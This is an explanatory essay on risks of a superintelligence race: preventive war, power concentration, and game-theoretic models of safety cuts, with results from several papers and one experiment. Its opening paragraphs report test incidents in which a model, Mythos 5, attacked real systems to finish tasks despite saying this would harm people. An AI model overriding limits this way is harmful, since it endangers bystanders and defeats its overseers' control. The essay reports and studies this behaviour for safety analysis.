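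Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, but when Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the British test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

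So capable models will sometimes override obvious limits to finish a task, and their makers may not know this beforehand. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not led it to expect anything so severe. But none of the incidents involved a lasting loss of control. The British institute shut down every run within an hour of the alarm and found no resulting harm. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had goals beyond the task or had tried to hide what they did. Careless testing also explains part of the incidents. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told *Scientific American* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

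None of this shows that a race caused the incidents, but it suggests that more time helps developers make models safer. When Anthropic re-created the conditions in a simulated test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes to its training probably explain the improvement, though it is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world.

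### War before anyone wins

A government that expected to lose the race, and thought losing would leave it defenceless, might launch a preventive attack to stop its rival from becoming stronger. Katzke and Futerman suggest it might choose a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. It would be gambling that the rival would not respond with all-out nuclear war.

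They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of this. The rival might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its project, but its data centres and power use would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might think it could still win, but the race would then be so close that either side could lose by slowing down for safety. If better protection against spies stops the rival from stealing the leader's work, the rival has more reason to destroy it.

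There are good reasons to doubt that a government would knowingly start such a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable, and a government would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to strike. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, and add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

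China might also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States build superintelligence first, steal what it could, and try to use the technology better. The think tank IAPS's paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, predicts that China will be able to follow the technical work inside American projects. But it notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

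Katzke and Futerman's argument also contains a tension. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, but the more sudden the jump, the less warning a rival would get. The rival would have to go to war on the evidence of large data centers and a forecast. Rendall and colleagues answer that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. That is plausible, but the government would have to see the improvement while it could still stop it.

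War by miscalculation needs fewer assumptions, since it could happen even if AI could not actually disarm a nuclear power. Nobody can count AI the way spies count missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they were ahead. One might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. A country that was falling behind might automate part of its decision to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did with a system nicknamed "Dead Hand". And much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China and the United States might fight over anyway. Rendall and colleagues do not put a probability on any of these scenarios.

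The political scientist Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks a faster race might be safer. In her view, the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge one another. Her argument depends on rivals being open about their progress, but countries in a race have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### Unchecked power for the winner

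Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the winner keeps control of its system and avoids a war, its own citizens could lose their freedom. A company, a project leader or part of the security services might control a machine more powerful than the rest of the state, which would make a coup far easier. Would-be dictators have usually needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, some of whom refuse. AI systems loyal to one person could do the same work without refusing.

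An AI that always obeys is ideal for a coup, so one safeguard would be to build AI that puts the constitution above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should disobey illegal orders. But an AI that sometimes refuses is harder to control, and harder to correct when its own judgement is wrong. Katzke and Futerman think that finding a good balance would take political philosophy and public debate as well as engineering, and that a hurried, secret project would allow little philosophy or debate.

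They accept that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they question whether the United States would still be democratic after winning. This is the most speculative of the three dangers. No recent test bears on it in the way the 2026 incidents bear on loss of control, and Rendall and colleagues mention it only in passing. It also does not depend on a race, since a slow project with no rivals could concentrate power too. Racing makes the danger worse mainly by removing the time and openness that courts, legislatures and voters would need to set limits. Such a concentration of power might be very hard to undo. Shulman and Armstrong had already named permanent totalitarianism as a possible result of one nation's monopoly.

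### Whether a rational government would still race

A government could accept all of this and still decide to race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It also considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. Building then carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and waiting a 20 per cent chance, so it builds. Its decision changes if it puts the chance of China going ahead below 10 per cent, or if it cares more about humanity's survival than its own. The physicist Arthur Compton said of the first atomic test that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind.

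Katzke and Futerman call the race a "trust dilemma" because they think the dangers are bad enough that each state prefers joint restraint to winning alone. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. On average, it gets 10*p* by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, by racing. Holding back is better if *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so a modest amount of trust would be enough.

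But that conclusion depends heavily on giving winning alone a value of only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become the prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better to race even if it fully trusted its rival. A government that believes in the prize but not in the dangers will assign winning a high value. Katzke and Futerman show that such a government is overlooking the dangers, but not that real governments will recognise them.

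Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly for safety. With a healthy lead, it could slow down at the critical moment, make its system safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Katzke and Futerman reply that a comfortable American lead might provoke China to attack, while a narrow one would leave no time for safety work. Their reply is good only if China would go to war over AI, which is one of the weaker claims in their argument. Rendall and colleagues object more simply that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

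## A model of why competitors cut safety

Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on how much a lead can improve safety, which in turn depends on how rivals respond. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a short mathematical model to work out that response in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal *AI and Society* published a version of it in 2016. Economists still build on the paper, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it on how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

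### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. They could be companies or states. Five quantities describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI before it takes any precautions. Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum called μ (the Greek letter mu).
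- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). It is also the chance that the team's AI will work without causing a disaster.
- *c* − *s* is the team's score. The team with the highest score wins.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. It measures how much a team loses when a rival wins safely instead of itself.

The payoffs depend on who wins and whether the winner's AI is safe.

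| Outcome | Payoff to the winner | Payoff to every other team |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's AI is safe | 1 | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 | 0 |

If enmity is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they see a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster. The American government in Katzke and Futerman's example saw Chinese dominance that way. The paper excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

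Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with precautions. When μ is 1, the best possible team taking every precaution ties with the worst possible team taking none. When μ is 3, it wins by two points.

Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win but makes winning worth less. A team that won with no precautions would get nothing, because a disaster would be certain. Each team therefore looks for the best balance, given what the others are doing. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, where every team has found that balance. They suggested that real teams might reach it gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others.

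### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second-best by Δ (the Greek letter delta). The leader chooses safety *s*. The second team starts Δ behind, so to overtake it must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ. It then has two options:

- If it overtakes the leader, it gets almost *s* − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*.

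The second team gains by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. So Δ/*e* is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. The leader has no reason to go lower, since that would add risk in a race it was already winning. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can choose total safety.

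For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the second team's is 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.3 to the second team, compared with 0.25 for letting the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.4, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to win, which would be worth no more to it than the 0.2 it gets from letting the leader win.

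The second team also cuts its precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the second team's safety level as (1 − *e*) times the leader's, which is 0.2 in this example. Both teams then score 0.4, and the leader wins ties in this model. If the second team were more careful, the leader could be too.

The more capable team wins, as it would have if both had taken every precaution, so cutting safety has only made the winner more likely to cause a disaster. If both teams could commit to total safety, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5. But once the leader had adopted total safety, the second team could cut its own safety level to just under 0.8, win the race and get a payoff of nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader knows this, so it does not adopt total safety.

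### The average race

The chance of a safe outcome in an average race depends on how far apart the top two teams are likely to be. If the capabilities of *n* teams are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two is μ/(*n* + 1). When μ is 1, the average gap is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five.

When enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. The chance of a safe outcome is therefore 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

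With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety averages 7/12, or about 58 per cent. The leader can set safety at twice its lead, up to a maximum of 1. It reaches that maximum in the quarter of races where its lead is more than 0.5. Without the cap, the average would be 2/3.

The paper's general formula gives the same results. When μ is no greater than *e*, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). When μ is greater than *e*, the formula adds (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) to account for leads that are larger than necessary. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12.

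### When teams know less

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. All the teams are in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* × *s* to the team, so the cut gains it ε × *e* × *s*/μ on average. The cut also adds ε/*n* to the chance of disaster, through races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

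Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that teams don't know their own capability was close to the real situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what money and skills they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this assumption as the minimum that states could know, and expect real states to have at least some idea of how to build a new technology.

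In a third version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. It chooses safety of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams are more careful. A capable team will probably win anyway, so cutting safety mostly makes its expected win riskier. A weak team has less to lose by cutting safety because it is less likely to win. With two teams and enmity of 1, the formula becomes *c*/2, so a team with a capability of 1 would choose safety of 0.5 and a team with 0.2 would choose 0.1.

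The table uses the paper's formulas to compare the chance of a safe outcome in each version.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's capability is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 100% | 44% | 58% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 3 | 100% | 85% | 70% |

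### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In the last row of the table, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 15 per cent when teams learn their own capability, and to 30 per cent when they also learn each other's. Skill matters a lot in this race, so a team that knows no one's capability has little reason to expect that skimping on safety will change the result, and its best choice is total safety.

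A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is fairly weak, with a capability below 2. But a weak team can win only if its rival is even weaker, and the two are seldom both that weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is less than one point behind, even if both are very capable. Teams are more often close together than both weak, and the difference grows as capability becomes more important. With μ at 10, the chance of disaster is about 1 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and nearly 10 per cent if all capabilities are public.

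Bostrom had earlier used the term "information hazard" for true information that can cause harm, and the paper presents this as an example. The formulas consistently support only the claim that teams are safest when they know nothing, but the abstract also says that the danger keeps rising as teams learn more about themselves and each other. In the first and third rows of the table, making capabilities public makes no difference to teams that already know their own. In the second row it makes them safer, because a leader facing a less hostile rival can see that it has room to be careful. If μ is 2 instead of 1 in that race, secrecy is slightly safer, with an 81 per cent chance of a safe outcome compared with 77 per cent when capabilities are public.

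Even that claim covers only accidents, since the model leaves out war. Rivals who cannot see each other's progress may be more likely to start a war by mistake, as Treder feared with nanofactories. Secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues noted.

### Skill, enmity and the number of teams

Disaster becomes less likely in all three versions as μ rises, because skipping precautions gives a team less of an advantage. When μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable and a tiny cut in safety is enough to win, so the only equilibrium is for every team to take almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology itself largely determines how much skill matters, but they suggested steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains a team little.

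Reducing the delay that safety causes would have the same effect, because μ measures skill relative to the delay from total safety. If precautions caused a third as much delay, μ would triple, for example from 1 to 3. With two teams, enmity of 1 and public capabilities, that change would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 33 to 70 per cent. Research that lets developers take the same precautions with less delay could therefore help a great deal, even if the teams remained just as hostile.

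Lower enmity also reduces the danger in every version of the model. The paper suggests reducing it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. In the version with public capabilities, for example, a lead of 0.2 allows only 20 per cent safety against a rival that considers defeat as bad as disaster, but it allows total safety if enmity is 0.2 or less.

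Adding teams usually increases the danger. When capabilities are public, a larger field tends to narrow the gap between the top two teams. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each has a smaller chance of winning in a larger field, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent. With μ at 5, it lowers the chance from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that race and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues did not think this was a good reason to break up a project, because it would help only in very specific situations and the former colleagues would have to forget how capable the others were.

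### What the result depends on

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of μ or *e* in a real race. The model shows that competitors who understand the danger, and would all be better off being careful, can still choose a high risk of disaster. That conclusion depends on several simplifications.

The model has only one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, a competitor that comes second may carry on and cause its own disaster. Coming second may also be tolerable, as Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence suggests it would be for a nuclear power. The model can partly allow for this with a lower value of *e*, although governments might still act as if *e* were high. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and their own version allows a team that is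 behind to win by chance.

The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage questioned this in comments included in *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book. He suggested that customers might reward careful companies, and that AI designed to work closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and valued it mainly for testing assumptions and inspiring better models.

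Brundage's objection narrows the model's scope but does not refute it. Teams in a race have good reason to take any precaution that also improves their product. The model covers the remaining precautions, such as months of extra testing before a release, which take time and may bring the developer no benefit that customers can see. If there are few of these, total safety slows a team only a little and μ is high. The number of such precautions is an engineering question that the model cannot be used to settle.

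Every disaster in the model is total and hurts all the teams equally, so the model leaves out small accidents that could warn the teams in time and disasters that mainly hurt the team responsible. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a total disaster need not mean extinction. An accident that led governments to ban the technology altogether might also leave every developer with nothing.

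Teams may take more risk if a disaster would be milder. Suppose that losing to a rival is half as bad as a disaster, so that enmity is 0.5. If the disaster became half as bad and losing stayed as bad as before, the two would be equally bad and enmity would rise to 1. With two teams, public capabilities and μ at 1, the chance of avoiding a disaster would fall from 58 to 33 per cent, because the teams would fear a disaster less. The model leaves out bystanders, who would suffer in a disaster but have no say in how much risk the teams take.

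The teams in the model cannot make agreements. They choose their safety levels once, without seeing the others' choices, so they cannot reward restraint or punish cheating later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, observe that coordination over time therefore does not arise. In their own model, competitors can watch one another and decide when to stop. Bova and colleagues keep the original model but add a pledge by the winner to give away part of its gains. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, bring in market size and limited resources.

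Teams could gain a lot by agreeing to take every precaution. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ at 1, each team has a one in two chance of winning and the winner avoids disaster a third of the time. Before the teams know who is ahead, each can therefore expect a payoff of 1/6. If both were certain to take every precaution, each could expect 1/2. But once they know who is ahead, the team behind gains nothing from such an agreement, because with enmity of 1 a rival's safe victory is worth no more to it than a disaster. At that level of enmity, an agreement would be easier to reach before a clear leader emerged.

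Finally, the model may be too optimistic because its teams judge the risk correctly. A team that chooses safety of 0.4 knows that it has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A real team's precautions might be only half as good as it thought, which would make the true chance 80 per cent. Teams that overestimate the risk would not cancel this out, because the least worried teams tend to take the lead, as Shulman and Armstrong warned.

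## What later models and experiments add

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, cannot respond to its rivals, and always loses to a team with a higher score. Later researchers changed these assumptions and asked narrower questions. Some of their answers conflict, mostly because the researchers disagree about what a rival would do if one side held back.

### Whether secrecy makes a race safer

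Emery-Xu and colleagues applied the 2013 model to two states and added luck. A state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably the better performer wins. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of the 2013 model.

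At every level of luck, states that know nobody's capability, not even their own, are at least as safe as states that each know only their own, which was one of the 2013 findings. The other finding, that making capabilities public can add danger, holds only when decisiveness is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below.

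As in the 2013 model, making capabilities public reassures rivals who are far apart but makes close rivals cut safety. Luck weakens the second effect because a small cut in safety no longer decides the race, so two evenly matched states quickly become more careful as *m* falls. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly.

Nobody can measure *m* in a real race, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early on, when it is unclear which approach will work, and to rise as success gets closer. If they are right, a race becomes more dangerous near its end, and openness about capabilities would help most at the beginning. Openness might do harm later, when governments would most want to know how close their rivals were.

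They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, which makes the race more dangerous. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk, so it takes fewer precautions. In the version where nobody's capability is known, if both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 1, each state chooses half as much safety as before.

### Why rivals might deploy too early

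It seems natural that a large enough disaster would frighten everyone into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not if the disaster hit both sides equally. Two states are deciding when to deploy a general AI, and five quantities matter:

- *V* is the value of the AI if it works safely.
- *I* is the cost of deploying it.
- *D* is what each side loses in a catastrophe.
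- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the side that comes second.
- π is the chance that the AI is safe. It grows with the time τ spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning.

If λ is 0.2 a year, π reaches 63 per cent after five years and 86 per cent after ten, with each year adding less than the one before.

The side that deploys first can expect (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other side can expect *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But deployment is worth its risks only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because states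 in it deploy even though they expect a net loss.

For example, suppose the winner takes everything, *I* is 1, *D* is 20 and both sides have spent five years on safety. Going first is better than going second once *V* passes 1.6, but the side that goes first expects a net loss until *V* reaches 13.2. If *V* is 5, the first side expects to lose 5.2 and the second 7.4. Raising *D* to 200 leaves the first threshold at 1.6 but raises the second to 118, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

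A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. In the same example, a state that thinks its system is 5 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's would deploy first for almost any prize. Tan concludes that a small AI disaster would not slow the race and might speed it up, because each side would become more afraid of the other's mistakes. Sharing the prize would help, and in the example the suicide region closes if the side that comes second gets about 47 per cent.

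But the comparison leaves out the case in which neither side deploys. In the example, that is worth 0 to each side, much better than losing 5.2. A state that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too, and a larger *D* would give it more reason to. Tan leaves this case out because he assumes the rival will accelerate once a race is under way. He contrasts his result with a RAND model of the decision to start racing, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. So the cancellation explains how fear of a disaster could fail to restrain two states that are each certain the other is about to deploy, but it does not show that they would become certain of this.

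### When rivals can pace themselves

Whether a state expects its rival to wait may depend on what each has seen the other do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that level, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

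A firm's profits grow with its own progress, at rate α at full speed, and shrink with its rival's progress, at rate β. The last quantity is the effective hazard *h*, a single yearly rate that sums up how dangerous it is to race from the edge of safety. "Pacing" means that both firms advance only as fast as safety does. The result depends on where *h* falls:

- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
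- If *h* is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If α is 40 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent, and safety advances at half of top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2. If the danger is the same at any distance beyond the safe level, these cutoffs correspond to yearly chances of disaster of about 10 and 18 per cent.

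The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together. Below it, both firms prefer the race despite the danger, though the public might not, since the firms count only their own lost profits. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Above it, the leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but each races if it expects the other to. This closely resembles the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe.

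Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which favours pacing. But in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, pacing requires the leader to eventually wait while the firm behind races to catch up. If safety has already fallen too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. Rivals who want to pace themselves therefore have a better chance if they start early.

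Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay of *L* years, when the rival releases its new system. A firm that breaks the pace gains a hidden lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. Pacing can last with any delay if the hazard is high, but with none, however short, if the hazard is low. At intermediate hazards, it lasts only if *L* is below a limit. In the example above, if the firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, the limit is about six months when the hazard is 0.11 and about three years when it is 0.15.

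This result differs from the finding that states are safest when they know nothing, because the two models describe different situations. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose only once, so information can only tempt or reassure them. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to catch cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. The main difficulty in applying them is that the race in their model has no finishing line. The firm that is behind still earns profits and can keep developing, so even a lasting lead never lets one firm overpower the other. The model fits states best if a state can survive coming second, as Fearon expects a nuclear power could.

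### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Competitors may go too fast because each wants to win the prize and because each bears only part of the harm that its speed might cause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines these two reasons separately for three AI companies going through a "takeoff period". This period begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper starts from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the period takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

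A delay of one month gives safety research time to reduce the hazard. A racing company accepts the delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*p*, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *p* is the prize's share of everything at stake. If one rule set the same pace for all the companies, they would together accept the delay whenever it reduced the hazard by at least *r*. With the paper's numbers, the minimum reduction is 8.3 per cent for a racing company and 0.25 per cent under the common rule.

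| | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard that its own research adds | about 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early does not help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the companies already take into account all the risk they add, only 39 per cent of the gap remains, and removing the contest closes it. The average of these two figures is 65 per cent. It falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

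These shares were not measured but depend on the assumption that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on making AI more capable. The calculation sets κ to the value that makes them do so, and therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other causes cannot explain.

If only one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three companies slow down. If every company instead raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would race harder, which would offset some of the benefit and leave the risk at 54 per cent. For the same reason, the paper predicts that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, will not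 slow the race.

Complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the coordinated pace. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, which restores some of the competition.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, challenge the common view that a moratorium on superintelligence would go against each state's interests. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster, while a state that pauses creates no risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and each state loses *C* in a disaster. *W* is the winner's advantage, much like enmity in the 2013 model. Unlike the 2013 model, this one allows a disaster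 to be worse than defeat even when the winner takes everything.

Racing against a state that pauses improves the odds of winning by an amount that depends on *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Here *s* is the safety of a racing state, 0.85, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state then has two thresholds:

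- If its rival pauses, it pauses when *C* is at least (*W*/(1 − *s*))(1 − exp(−*B*))*q* − 1.
- If its rival races, it pauses when *C* is at least (*sW*/(1 − *s*))(exp(*B*) − 1)*q* − 1.

The table applies these formulas to two equally capable states, so *q* is one half.

| Race between equals | A joint pause is stable if *C* is at least | A state pauses even if its rival races if *C* is at least |
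|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1. A joint pause is therefore stable if a disaster is worse than defeat by at least 1.6 times the gap between defeat and victory. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably put *C* far above 1.6. But joint racing is also stable for values of *C* up to 8.9, and the states need to trust each other to avoid it.

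The outcome can differ when one state is ahead. Suppose the values are those in the first row and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the state behind races because it is unlikely to win otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the size of the disaster matters because a state that pauses lowers the overall chance of one. In Tan's main model, the size cancels out because the AI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it and someone is about to deploy it, so one state's restraint does not change that chance. The two models therefore give opposite predictions about the effect of a small AI disaster that frightened governments. Roussel and colleagues would expect it to make a moratorium more likely.

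They also make the moratorium look more attractive than a real one might be. In their model, one of the two states still builds superintelligence after they pause, and does so with no risk, so the moratorium is closer to a promise to be careful than to a ban. A state that expected to go without superintelligence for decades would have less reason to agree. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023 as evidence that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. These show growing concern, but not how much risk a government would accept in order to win.

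### How people and language models play the race

All of these models assume that competitors calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple two-player race. In each round, both players simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe advances a player by 1.0 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more in that round, whatever the other player does.

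The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it has a one in five chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment, multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who played Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40 per cent chance of ending with nothing. The loser always keeps its earnings from the rounds.

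In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. If both always play Unsafe, each can expect 61 points when the maximum is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 and 7 when it is 90. So both players are strongly tempted to take risks at all three risk levels, but constant risk-taking by both is clearly worse than joint safety only when the maximum is 60 or 90 per cent.

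Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Their scores on a separate test of risk appetite also did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

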